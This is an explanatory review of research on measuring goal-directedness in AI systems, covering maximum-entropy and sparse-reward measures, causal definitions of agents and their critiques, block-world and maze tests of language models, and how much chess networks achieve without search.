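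One of their theorems helps test for distant goals. Suppose a shopkeeper's decisions this month can affect next year's profit only through the shop's condition at the end of the month (its stock, cash and reputation). The decisions must then be at least as goal-directed towards that condition as towards next year's profit. A tester who finds no goal-directedness towards the month-end condition can therefore rule out the distant goal without waiting a year. A high score for the month-end condition doesn't establish the distant goal, because the shopkeeper may not be looking past the end of the month. The tester must also be able to run other policies in the same environment, which is much harder in a shop than in a game.

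### Policies that suit many goals

MEG with a known goal tests one utility function at a time. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, start from the idea that a goal-directed policy should be close to optimal for many reward functions, especially sparse ones, which reward only a few states. A sparse reward requires foresight because most steps towards it earn nothing. They imagine picking one policy at random from all possible policies, and another by inventing a random sparse reward and finding a near-optimal policy for it. A policy's goal-directedness is then

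G(π) = P(π | sparse reward) / P(π | random policy).

A simple model of a thermostat has ten possible room temperatures, where heating raises the temperature by one step and switching off lowers it by one. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible rules for when to heat. If a positive reward is placed on one temperature at random, the best rule is to heat below that temperature and switch off above it. At the rewarded temperature itself, the two actions are usually equally good, so one can be picked at random. A typical thermostat rule then comes up about one time in ten, compared with one in 1,024 if the rule were chosen at random, which makes G about 100. By this measure a thermostat is clearly goal-directed, at least within this small model.

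Counting policies this way is impossible in larger environments, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to tell which of the two methods produced a policy. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of policies from each method and gives a probability p to the sparse-reward method, then G = p / (1 − p), so a probability of 0.9 corresponds to a G of 9. In random environments with ten states, the best clue was whether a policy contained actions that left the agent in the same state, which policies made for a reward mostly avoided.

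They also tried the idea on Llama-2-7B, a small language model from 2023. They fine-tuned copies on maths problems, correcting some on every token and others on a single random token per text, as a rough analogue of sparse reward. A classifier could distinguish the two kinds from their internal activity, even for copies trained on a different set of problems. This is weak evidence about goals, because a model corrected on one token per text is still learning to predict the next token and has no more need to plan ahead than the others. The classifier may instead have detected a trace of the training method.

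### Definitions by mechanism or cause

Evan Hubinger and colleagues proposed a stricter definition in 2019, under which a learned system is an optimiser if it internally searches through possibilities and scores them against an objective it represents. Xu and Rivera describe this as having a "goal-slot". The chess planner qualifies because it compares moves using an explicit measure of success. The thermostat represents its objective as a temperature setting but doesn't search, and the chess table does neither.

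This definition fits a common worry in AI safety, that if a system contains a search procedure with an objective, a small error in the objective could redirect all of the system's competence towards the wrong outcome. The definition is difficult to apply to neural networks, where nobody has labelled the goal or the search. Ngo has pointed out how hard it is to say what would count as an explicit representation of either. The evidence of look-ahead in Leela's network doesn't settle whether that network meets the definition.

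*Discovering agents* (Zachary Kenton and colleagues, 2023) defines agents causally, as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects. If an electrician rewired a room so that the heating switch turned on a cooler, a thermostat would still turn the switch on when the room was cold, making it colder, so the thermostat fails the test. Similarly, if a new rule made the player who delivers checkmate lose, a lookup table of chess moves would still deliver checkmate. A planner given the new rule would avoid checkmate, but one still using the old rules would make the same mistake as the table.

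However, the result depends on what we count as part of the system. If the new rule had come in before the programmer filled the table, the planner would have supplied different moves. Together, the table and the process that produced it respond to consequences, although the finished table alone doesn't. Similarly, a trained network would have learned different behaviour under different rewards, but may not adapt once training stops. MacDermott and colleagues raise a related objection to Kenton's method. They point out that researchers can draw the same causal situation with or without separate variables for how each part works, and the method identifies an agent in only one of the drawings. They also object that the method classifies systems only as agents or non-agents, rather than by degree, and has no practical implementation.

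### Does a memorised policy have a goal?

The chess table and the planner make the same moves, so they get the same MEG score. When the environment is fully visible and the utility function is known, any two policies with the same average utility get the same score, even if they act differently. For a single decision, this follows from the formula for π*. The logarithm of the probability π* gives the chosen option is β times that option's utility, minus a term that doesn't depend on the choice. The average of this logarithm therefore depends on the system being measured only through the average utility it achieves.

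This isn't a flaw for Dennett's purposes, because an opponent who assumes that the table is trying to win will predict its moves as well as anyone could, and will still lose to it. Where the goal came from doesn't affect how the table plays, though one could argue, as Block did about the conversation machine's intelligence, that the goal really belongs to whatever filled the table.

The score becomes misleading when someone uses it to predict behaviour in new circumstances. On the 20 by 20 grid, the robot with a table and the robot with a map get the same score until somebody moves a wall, and then only the one with the map can adapt. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG describes behaviour only in the circumstances tested, and suggest measuring it again after deliberately changing them. Repeated tests would distinguish the two robots without anybody looking inside them.

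A behavioural definition of a goal is more useful for asking whether shallow systems can pursue goals effectively, provided that the tests include changed circumstances. A definition that required internal search would settle the question in advance, because no system without search could count as pursuing a goal.

### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their objections concern systems that are unable to reach a goal. If there is no cheese in the maze, or the mouse has turned to stone, every way of acting does equally well, so maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is always zero. The score then can't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese but can't get it from one that doesn't care. MacDermott and colleagues intended this, because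 they think a system can't be directed at something it can't affect. Another solution, which Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge, is to estimate what a system can do and then check how fully it uses that ability, as Tom Everitt and colleagues have done with language models.

Their objection about how to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and its behaviour in one maze fits all three. The cliff experiment shows the same problem. With four goal squares, the policy scored 18.9 for the reward it was built to maximise and about 35 for the utility function that the algorithm found, because the policy always headed for the nearest squares. MEG therefore tends to favour the narrowest goal that fits. A tester could block the nearest squares to see whether the policy goes to the others, but such tests can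 only distinguish between descriptions the tester has thought of.

Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that MEG's causal diagrams assume a single agent. When two mice compete for the same cheese and move at the same time, the best move for each depends on the other's, so the diagram contains loops and the usual calculation doesn't work. Game theory has methods for such cases, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The same problem arises for a shop with a competitor across the street. One workaround is to treat the competitor's policy as fixed and measure the shopkeeper against it, but this ignores bluffs and threats.

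They are equally doubtful about looking for goals inside a system. Two networks can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, and part of a goal may lie outside the system, as when a mouse finds cheese by seeking something yellow. To test this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks. They then trained probes, small models that read information out of a network, to tell from each network's parameters which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. This isn't strong evidence that networks don't encode goals, because a network with hidden units can store the same function in many different arrangements of parameters, and most interpretability work looks at a network's activity while it runs rather than at its parameters.

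Rajcic and Søgaard conclude more broadly that a measurement describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system alone. Defenders of measurement can accept most of this. Orseau and colleagues put the word "relative" in their subtitle, and MEG explicitly depends on the choice of goal and variables. Once those choices are fixed, anyone who repeats the calculation for the two buttons will get 0.37. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to treating such measures as practical tools with stated assumptions. They would prefer to observe how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations with many agents, though they concede that simulations may go out of date as people find new uses for AI.

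### What behaviour leaves open

Knowing a system's goal isn't always enough to predict what it will do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies an agent that always picks the action with the best expected result according to its world model. In most of the paper's theorems, the observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise and sees how every action turns out in the training environment, and the agent predicts those results correctly. The observer is missing only the rest of the agent's world model.

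In their main example, an AI chooses between two treatments, X and Y, for patients whose blood pressure is at level A or level B. Of every 100 patients, 40 are at level A, where X helps all 40 and Y helps 20. The other 60 are at level B, where each treatment helps 20. Overall, X helps 60 patients and Y helps 40, so the AI prescribes X.

Now suppose every patient starts taking a second drug that holds blood pressure at level A. The observer knows what the AI predicts for the 40 patients who were already at that level, but can't tell from its past behaviour what it would predict for the other 60 at level A. If it predicts that Y would help all 60 and X none, its totals will be 80 successes for Y and 40 for X, and it will switch to Y. If it predicts the opposite, the totals will be 100 for X and 20 for Y. The AI's estimate of X's advantage could therefore be anything from −40 to +80 patients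 per hundred.

The range would be narrower if more of the original patients had been at level A. It is widest when the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed but not what. Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer then can't rule out any decision. Uncertainty about the goal makes prediction harder still. If the AI is maximising its own idea of health rather than the measured outcome, and the two agree in at least 90% of the cases where treatment works, the range widens to between −64 and +82. If there is no known connection between them, the range is −100 to +100.

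These results apply to agents that reason from a world model. A memorised policy with no input for the second drug would keep acting as before. That makes it easier to predict here than an agent that understands the drug, but it may also be worse for the patients.

Defenders of measurement can reply that an observer who can't predict an agent's exact choice may still be able to rule out a dangerous one, which is often what matters for safety. Developers can also examine or design the world model directly, and Bellot and colleagues see their results as an argument for doing so. They also prove that the bounds tighten when the observer has seen an agent perform competently in several environments. The owner of a shop run by such a system could therefore test it with higher supplier prices, a new competitor or a broken freezer before relying on it. Each trial narrows the range of beliefs and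 goals that fit the system's behaviour, but the owner can't anticipate every change the shop will face.

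## Do language models use their abilities for the goals they are given?

A language model running a shop might lose money because it can't work out what to stock, or because it can but doesn't use that ability. The accounts would look the same either way. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) can't distinguish a lack of ability from a failure to use it, because it depends only on how a system acts.

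*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Language Models* (Arike, Donoway and Hobbhahn, 2024) describes a test much like the shop. A model received a budget and a list of business decisions, and had to choose the most profitable ones it could afford. GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, earned more than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, which earned more than random choice. But GPT-3.5 Turbo made more than five errors per run, mostly by exceeding the budget, while GPT-4o averaged less than one. GPT-3.5 Turbo's lower profit is therefore weak evidence that it tried less hard. The researchers deliberately counted competence as part of goal-directedness, because an agent that can't achieve a harmful goal is less dangerous. Testing whether a model uses the abilities it has requires a measure that accounts for differences in ability.

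### Scoring a model against its own abilities

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, proposed such a measure. They define goal-directedness (GD) as

GD = (E[R] − E[R₀]) / (E[R*] − E[R₀])

where R is the return, meaning the total reward the model earns on a task, R₀ is the return from acting at random, and R* is the best return that a policy with the model's own abilities could earn. E stands for the average over many runs.

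Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two of five blocks, whose heights are 9.2, 8.8, 7, 6.5 and 6 cm. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the best pair makes 18 cm. If a model can measure well enough to find the best pair every time, but its towers average only 17 cm, then

GD = (17 − 15) / (18 − 15) = 2/3.

A model with poorer measuring skills might be unable to average more than 17 cm even using its full abilities. The same towers would then earn it a score of (17 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 1, which is full goal-directedness. A score of 0 means the model did no better than random, and a score above 1 means the testers underestimated its abilities.

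### The block experiments

R* is difficult to determine because nobody can observe what a model would do if it used its abilities fully. Everitt and colleagues estimated it by testing each model on the parts of a task separately. In their text-based block world, block heights range from 5 to 10 cm. A model can measure a block any number of times, but every reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For a 9 cm block, a single reading is typically off by about 0.9 cm, and the average of nine readings by about 0.3 cm. The researchers told the model in its instructions that readings are noisy and that repeating them helps.

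In the information-gathering task, the model has to build the tallest possible two-block tower. In the matching subtask, it only has to find the height of one block. To estimate R*, Everitt and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations for each task and setting. Each simulation takes the true heights of a set of blocks and adds to each an error drawn from those the model made in the subtask. It then picks the two blocks that appear tallest and records their combined true height.

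In the cognitive-effort task, the model is given the block heights and must divide all the blocks into two towers of roughly equal height. Five blocks can be divided in 15 ways. The subtasks test how many divisions the model can list, how accurately it adds up the heights, and whether it picks the best division from a list. A third task also requires the model to build the towers. Each action has a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and a passage from Wikipedia has a 20% chance of appearing as a distraction. The final task combines the others, so the model must measure the blocks, choose a division and build the towers.

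Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Each model did every task and subtask 30 times with three, four and five blocks. All of them could write out reasoning before each action, but they left out models trained specifically for long reasoning, because these often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them.

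Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall on the tasks that involved measuring was too small to be certain of. The clearest sign of a shortfall was that every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several readings, and went ahead without doing so. Three of its readings were within 0.64 cm of each other, which is less than the typical error for blocks of that size, so it couldn't tell which of those three blocks was tallest, and it then built a poor pair of towers.

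In the building task, too, some models did not fully use their abilities. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect when told exactly which towers to build, but did no better than the other models when they also had to choose the towers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash also made mistakes here, but about as many as their separate abilities predicted, so they scored highly for using their abilities.

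### Why did the models measure so little?

One possible explanation is that models perform worse as the text they have to read gets longer. Everitt and colleagues tested this on the Gemini models by leading them through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation, which made the text at least as long as in the full task. The models generally did better this way than when they organised the task themselves, so length is not the main cause, although Gemini 1.5 Flash had trouble with the longer text.

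When Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" in the information-gathering task, it built taller towers, especially with five blocks. When they told it "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother", it built shorter ones. Even with encouragement, its towers were well short of the height its measuring skill allowed. If the only problem had been that it misunderstood how much accuracy mattered, the encouragement should have helped more.

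The models may also have been following other goals from their training. Developers often train models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with taking nine readings of a block. In the business test, GPT-4o did badly when the most profitable options were illegal or against company values. Arike and colleagues thought this might be because it was trained to be harmless. In both cases, a low score for the stated goal could reflect a compromise between goals.

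These results don't fit easily with a simple version of the claim that language models only match patterns. The models had learned to repeat noisy measurements and average them, and they did so when the question was about measurement, but they didn't reliably apply that skill wherever the goal required it. The skill may be partly tied to the wording of the request, which is a kind of shallow pattern. However, a thorough worker who has learned to be quick could make the same mistake, and the experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations.

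### Objections to the measure

*GDM paper*, an online commentary on the study, objects that the best models already scored close to the maximum. By its reading, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 scored over 95%, and even GPT-4 scored over 70%. The test therefore can't show whether a later model is more goal-directed than Claude 3.7. The same scores also fit the point Everitt and colleagues emphasise, that models fell short even on modest tasks with at most five blocks.

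A high score may also overstate how fully a model uses its abilities. R* is based on the model's performance in the subtasks, where it may not have done its best either. In one subtask run, Gemini 1.5 Flash measured a block three times and submitted the average, which was 0.2 cm off. It could have taken 30 measurements, so its true ability was higher than this result suggests. Everitt and colleagues assume that small tasks need less goal-directedness than large ones, which seems reasonable, but if the model does less than its best in a subtask, R* falls and the score rises.

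The commentary's other main objection is that the method needs tasks that divide cleanly into subtasks, with a formula for predicting the overall result from the parts. A tester can calculate the best tower from a list of measuring errors, but not a shop's best possible profit from separate tests of arithmetic, negotiation and stocktaking, because profit also depends on how the shopkeeper combines these skills and on what customers do.

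Everitt and colleagues reply that goal-directedness seems to be a fairly stable property of a model, so scores on tasks that divide cleanly should be informative about other tasks. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar, apart from the Gemini models, in a test of whether a model would rebuild a collapsed tower. But all these tests used the same block world, and Everitt and colleagues suggest that it would take hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains to establish that goal-directedness is stable across tasks.

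### Newer models

No one seems to have published a repeat of the block test on 2026 models, but related tests have found similar weaknesses. *OdysseyArena* (2026) tests whether agents can discover how an unfamiliar environment works. In 38 of 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a much later model than those in the block study, the agent explored too little and settled early on a poor strategy. In 27 of the failed runs, including some of those 38, it found relevant information but later failed to retrieve it or gave it too little weight. These counts cover only failed runs, so they don't show how often the model explored well.

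In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) tested whether models solve a problem less reliably when it shares a prompt with others. They chose problems that a model had solved in all three attempts when each was given alone, then put several of them, unchanged, into one prompt. The accuracy of Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, fell by about 7 percentage points on difficult science questions when it received ten at a time. Most responses across the models and datasets used less than a quarter of the available text length, so the models weren't running out of space.

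They trace the loss to shorter reasoning. For each model and dataset, the reasoning per problem shrank roughly as a power of the number of problems k,

reasoning with k problems / reasoning alone ≈ k^m

with a median m of −0.54. At that value, a problem in a batch of ten gets about 29% of the reasoning it would get alone. Easy problems still come out right, because the models spend more than necessary on them, while problems that need long reasoning begin to fail. Nobody had told the models to economise.

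Li and colleagues' finding resembles the missing measurements, though their problems were independent rather than steps towards one goal. The models could solve each problem, but when they received several at once, they judged poorly how much work each one needed. The loss in accuracy can be small, however. Opus 5's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points when it received six science questions at a time from the whole set, including ones it sometimes got wrong.

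Researchers call the failure to act on correct reasoning a knowing-doing gap. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Gemma2 27B, a Google model from 2024, repeatedly chose between options with unknown payoffs. Before choosing, it had to score each option by combining the option's average payoff so far with a bonus for options it had rarely tried. Its written reasoning was correct 89% of the time, but its choices often didn't follow from that reasoning.

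*STOCKTAKE* (2026) examines this question in a simulated restocking task. It scores an agent 0 if it does no better than a simple restocking rule that ignores warning signs, and 1 if it matches a program that draws the best inferences from the same information the agent receives. The scale resembles Everitt and colleagues' formula, but its upper reference point is ideal reasoning rather than the agent's own ability. Separate measures record how long the agent takes to notice a problem and whether it acts on what it has noticed. This approach avoids having to predict performance on a whole task from its parts, although the designers must still know the hidden workings of the simulated world.

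### A language model in a maze

When a model makes a wrong move, its behaviour alone doesn't show whether it misread its situation or failed to pursue its goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines both the behaviour and the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, a small model with public parameters that OpenAI released in August 2025.

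At each step the model received a maze as a grid of text symbols showing the walls, its own position and the goal. It wrote out its reasoning and chose to go up, down, left or right. It had no record of its earlier moves. The grids ranged in size from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells, and in layout from open floors to dense mazes with no circular routes. Arghal and colleagues generated 300 random grids and ran the model 10 times on each, then used a search algorithm to check whether each move lay on a shortest path.

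The model made optimal moves 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% of the time on the largest. Obstacles had a larger effect, reducing accuracy from 100% on grids without them to 66.6% in the densest mazes. A program that numbers the cells outwards from the goal would make no mistakes on any of these grids, so the model wasn't reliably carrying out such a procedure. It wasn't recalling stored answers either, since the grids were random. It seems to use methods that work on many new grids but become unreliable when the route requires detours. The test used the model's low reasoning setting because at higher settings it often failed to finish reasoning about large, dense grids.

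Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference to accuracy or success. A policy that had learned a surface habit, such as preferring to move right, should have done worse on some of these versions. The result is evidence against such habits, but not against rules of thumb that work equally well in every direction, such as heading for the goal and going around obstacles.

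The model handled useless objects less well. In one set of mazes, a locked door blocked the route and the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded in all 100 runs, with 98.7% of its moves optimal, so it could handle an intermediate goal. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In another maze, two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, which the model collected in 67.3% of runs.

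Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games and sometimes acts on that association even when it conflicts with the goal. The moves towards the key are the best evidence in their study for shallow pattern-matching, because the instructions asked for the shortest route and a key without a door can't shorten it. But only about 3% of moves in the mazes without doors were non-optimal, and some of those would have led towards the key by chance. The prompt also explained how keys and doors work even when there was no door, which may have drawn attention to the key.

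The model had much more trouble when part of the maze was hidden. Cells became visible once the model came near them and stayed visible, and the model was given a record of its earlier moves. It still retraced its steps unnecessarily, walked into walls and headed for known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a far stronger model, also backtracked needlessly and returned to dead ends. Its written reasoning was mostly about the next move and hardly mentioned past ones. Arghal and colleagues gave no success rates for this test. GPT-6 Astra's later results on ARC-AGI-3 also show that a language model can explore unfamiliar games efficiently. The failure still matters for open-ended objectives, because much of the situation is usually hidden when pursuing them.

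### What the model's internal activity contains

To find out what information about the maze the model had encoded, Arghal and colleagues trained probes on its internal activity at the end of the prompt, before it had written any reasoning. The probes used that activity and a cell's coordinates to classify the cell as wall, open floor, agent or goal. Probes that were small neural networks were right about 70% to 75% of the time, depending on the size of the grid, while simpler linear probes never exceeded 40%. The decoded map was blurred, with several neighbouring cells marked as the agent or the goal, but the most likely position for each was on average less than two steps from the true one, even on the largest grids.

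The maze was already in the prompt, so the probes show only that the model had carried forward a rough summary of it. They don't show that it could predict the results of its moves, as a full world model would. The summary would still be useful to any system trying to reach a goal, whether or not it plans.

The decoded maps may also explain some errors. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures come from an imprecise internal map of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The evidence for this is suggestive but not strong, because an imprecise map will make some wrong moves look right by chance, and the model's moves fitted the real grid better overall than the decoded one.

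Another set of probes was used to predict the next ten moves at once. Using the model's activity from before reasoning, they got the next move right 41.5% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. With activity from after reasoning, this rose to 66.5%. For the next five moves together, the probes did better with the activity from before reasoning, but were still right only 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would be right about 0.1% of the time, but that is easy to beat because routes often continue in a straight line. So a single forward pass contains some information about the coming route, but far less than a complete plan.

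Meanwhile, the accuracy of reading the map fell from 75% to 60% after reasoning. Arghal and colleagues think the model's activity shifts from describing the maze to selecting the next move. That would fit with the model working out its route in writing and then needing to keep only the result.

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the model used the information their probes found, Arghal and colleagues replaced the activity in one layer with activity from a version of the maze in which the agent or the goal was elsewhere. This never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, but replacing the activity in all layers did. The information that determines the move is apparently spread across layers, and the activity that the probes read has not been shown to influence that choice.

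### Knowing where the wall is and walking into it

Some of the same researchers studied this gap in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They gave GPT-OSS-20B a single 9 by 9 maze with a key and a door. They used probes to estimate the model's belief about its position, and its past choices to estimate how much it valued each position. They then calculated how much less value each move had than the best move from the estimated position. The average loss was 0.467 on their scale when the model had to answer without reasoning, and 0.268 with reasoning.

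Reasoning therefore made the model's moves fit its apparent beliefs better, even though those beliefs became harder to decode. On positions not seen in training, the probes identified the exact cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. The main weakness is the estimate of the model's preferences, which predicted only 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing. Part of the measured gap may therefore come from errors in this estimate.

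Okcu and colleagues also describe three cases in which the model walked into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. Three cases can't show how common this is, but they show that a model can have the relevant fact available and still choose as if it didn't.

Okcu and colleagues found that the model's written reasoning affected its moves much more than their edits to its internal activity did. When they gave the model reasoning from a different decision and forced it to choose, its move tended to follow that reasoning. If the model used an internal map to choose its moves, changing the map should have changed the move, but the edits may have missed the parts of the network that matter.

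## How well can a policy pursue one fixed goal without searching?

When a language model walks into a wall that it has correctly described, the fault could be in the network, in its written reasoning or in the link between them. Board games give a cleaner measure of what a network can do alone. The goal is always to win, the rules are exact, and researchers can switch off the search in programs such as Leela that combine a network with search. The drop in the program's rating shows how much the search contributed.

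### Imitating Stockfish

Ruoss and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, wanted to know how much of a search program's skill they could transfer to a network. Stockfish scores moves in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. They converted each score c into a percentage chance of winning with

win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 · c))

so a lead of one pawn counts as 59% and a lead of five pawns as 86%. They then divided the range from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins, each about 0.8 points wide. The network receives a position, written as 77 symbols, together with one legal move, and outputs a probability for each bin. Training shifts probability towards the bin that contains Stockfish's figure, with some credit for neighbouring bins. The full run had 10 million steps of 4,096 examples each, so the network saw each evaluation two or three times. During play, a move's value is the average over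 the bins, weighted by their probabilities.

In tests with smaller networks, those trained to predict a value for every move solved 83.3% of puzzles, while those trained to predict only Stockfish's preferred move solved 65.7%. Most of this advantage seems to come from having more data, since a typical position supplies about 30 move values but only one preferred move. A comparison with equal amounts of data largely supported this explanation.

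In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, the largest network was rated 2299 and its teacher, Stockfish, was rated 2711. With that gap, the network should take about 8.5% of the points in a match against its teacher. Stockfish was rated 2935 when it spent roughly the same total time searching the position as a whole instead of each move separately. Larger networks played better, but the gains became smaller. Going from 9 million parameters to 136 million added 234 rating points, and then doubling the size added 40. Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether further growth would close the gap.

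The network receives only the current position, so it can't detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time, which makes the game a draw. The researchers added a check that resets the value of such a move to 50%, but the network still can't plan ahead to avoid being forced into a repetition. Stockfish also helped to finish won games, so the rating of 2895 against humans doesn't measure the network alone. The researchers also couldn't rule out that opponents who played the network many times would find weaknesses to exploit.

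### What search adds

The same tournament included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero. Ruoss and colleagues tested each program's policy and value outputs separately without search, then together with 400 steps of tree search.

| How the program chose its move | AlphaZero rating | AlphaZero puzzles | Leela rating | Leela puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy output, one forward pass | 1777 | 56.1% | 2292 | 88.6% |
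| Value output, looking one move ahead | 1992 | 82.0% | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Both outputs with 400 search steps | 2470 | 95.6% | 2858 | 99.6% |

Search added 693 Elo points to AlphaZero's policy and 566 to Leela's. Looking one move ahead accounted for between a fifth and a third of that gain. But a better network can make up for a lot of search. Leela's value output alone came within about 50 points of AlphaZero with its full 400 search steps.

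The gap was much wider for AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind described in 2017, which learned entirely by playing against itself. It was rated 5,185 on DeepMind's scale with search and 3,055 with its network alone. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 was rated 3,144. The network could therefore play at about a professional's level with a single pass per move, but it would almost never have beaten the complete program.

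### Trading training for search

In 2021, Andy Jones measured how much search extra training can replace, using AlphaZero-style players of Hex, a game of connecting opposite sides of a board, on boards up to 9 by 9. With ten times as much computation in training, a player needed only about one-fifteenth as much computation during play to reach the same strength, down to a minimum of one evaluation per move.

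Whether the extra training is worthwhile depends on how much people use the program. Let T be the compute used to train it and S the compute used for all the searching it will ever do. Training ten times as long adds 9T and saves 14/15 of S, so it reduces total compute if S is more than about 9.6 times T. A popular chess program could easily do that much searching, but a program built for one match wouldn't. Jones's rate comes from small boards, where a computer can generate as many practice games as needed, so there is no reason to expect the same figure for a shop.

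In chess, a policy that doesn't search can outperform a weaker one that does. *CHSM8* (2026) reports that search raises the rating of a network called ChessLFM from 1687 to 2001, but makes each move take about 30 times as long. Two of the three CHSM8 networks rated 50 to 70 points higher than ChessLFM with search, using only one forward pass per move.

### Stronger players without search

Much of the progress since the DeepMind study has come from adapting the network's design to the chessboard. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, gave their network one input for each of the 64 squares and let it learn how the squares relate to each other. Standard methods for encoding position weaken the connection between distant inputs, but a bishop in one corner matters a great deal to the opposite corner. They trained the largest version, with 243 million parameters,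 on 500 million games Leela had played against itself using search. It reached a rating of 2347 when choosing moves in one pass, about 50 points above DeepMind's largest network, with about a thirtieth of the computation.

A later version in *Chessformer* reached a rating of 2374 in one pass and 2466 when it compared the positions after each legal move. The same network made Leela's full engine more than 100 points stronger than an older type of network did. Leela engines with Chessformer networks won several computer tournaments that included Stockfish. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) quotes a computer rating list that put Stockfish at 3652 and Leela at 3444 in April 2026, both with search. That list uses a different scale from the search-free tests, so its ratings can't be compared directly with theirs.

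Even for the same networks, ratings can differ between tests. In the tests for *CHSM8*, DeepMind's 136-million-parameter network scored 2584 and its 270-million-parameter one 2505, whereas Ruoss and colleagues rated the larger one higher. Tests against people are scarcer. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), one of Leela's networks, playing without search, won all five games against a player rated above 2100, an impressive result but from a very small sample.

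A learned policy can occasionally recognise what a search misses. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which Leela, in a lost position, built a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side can't break. After examining 11 billion positions, Stockfish still rated itself ahead by the equivalent of seven pawns, and it continued to rate its position as winning for over 100 moves before the game ended in a draw. Monroe and Chalmers' network recognised the position as probably drawn and gave the only saving move a probability of 92.8% in a single pass. Stockfish's search kept finding moves that preserved its advantage, but no line it could reach showed that the advantage couldn't be turned into a win. Monroe and Chalmers chose this game to illustrate their network's strengths, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

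Long forced sequences are a more systematic weakness of the networks. Miłosz and colleagues tested the strongest one-pass Leela network on checkmates of known length. It solved 99.9% of mates in one move, 92.6% of mates in three and 58.0% of mates in five. The network must be less accurate on the early moves, where the mate is still far away, because if it were right 99.9% of the time at every move, it would solve more than 99% of the mates in five.

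Further training by reward helped only a little. After about 2,000 steps of self-play, the best version had gained 17 rating points, give or take about 8, and accuracy on mates in four had risen from 77% to roughly 81%. The improvements came in positions where the original network had already ranked the winning move second or third. Training did not recover any solution that the original network had given a probability below about 5%.

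### Unfamiliar positions and other rules

All these results come from ordinary chess, where even a new position resembles many in the training data. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, built a harder test. They trained a 270-million-parameter network on DeepMind's data to copy Stockfish's preferred move, after removing about 2.5 million positions that can arise only after a pawn is promoted to another piece. The network never saw a side with three queens, or with two bishops on squares of the same colour. Its Lichess rating was about 1550, much weaker than DeepMind's best network, so its failures don't show how the strongest networks would perform.

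Nothing forced the network to choose legal moves, yet it did so 100% of the time in familiar positions, about 97% of the time in positions with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops, and 90.2% of the time on artificial boards with up to four rooks and fifteen knights. A system that had only memorised moves for particular boards couldn't have done this.

The network chose good moves less reliably. Its move matched Stockfish's first choice in 56% of ordinary test positions, 30% of those with extra pieces and 2% of those full of knights. The last figure probably exaggerates the failure, because a side with fifteen knights often has many winning moves. On puzzles, where usually only one move works, the drop was small, from 58.8% of familiar puzzles solved completely to 54.7% of unfamiliar ones.

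The researchers also tested the network on Chess960, which shuffles the back-row pieces at the start. In ordinary chess, the network finished third in a tournament with five weakened versions of Stockfish, 115 points above the one set to level 2. In Chess960, it finished fifth, 124 points below the same opponent. Its rating on Lichess hardly changed, however. Mészáros and colleagues suggest this is because human players also lose the help of memorised openings, while Stockfish searches the same way from any starting position. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) describes DeepMind's much stronger network as also falling closer to amateur level in Chess960.

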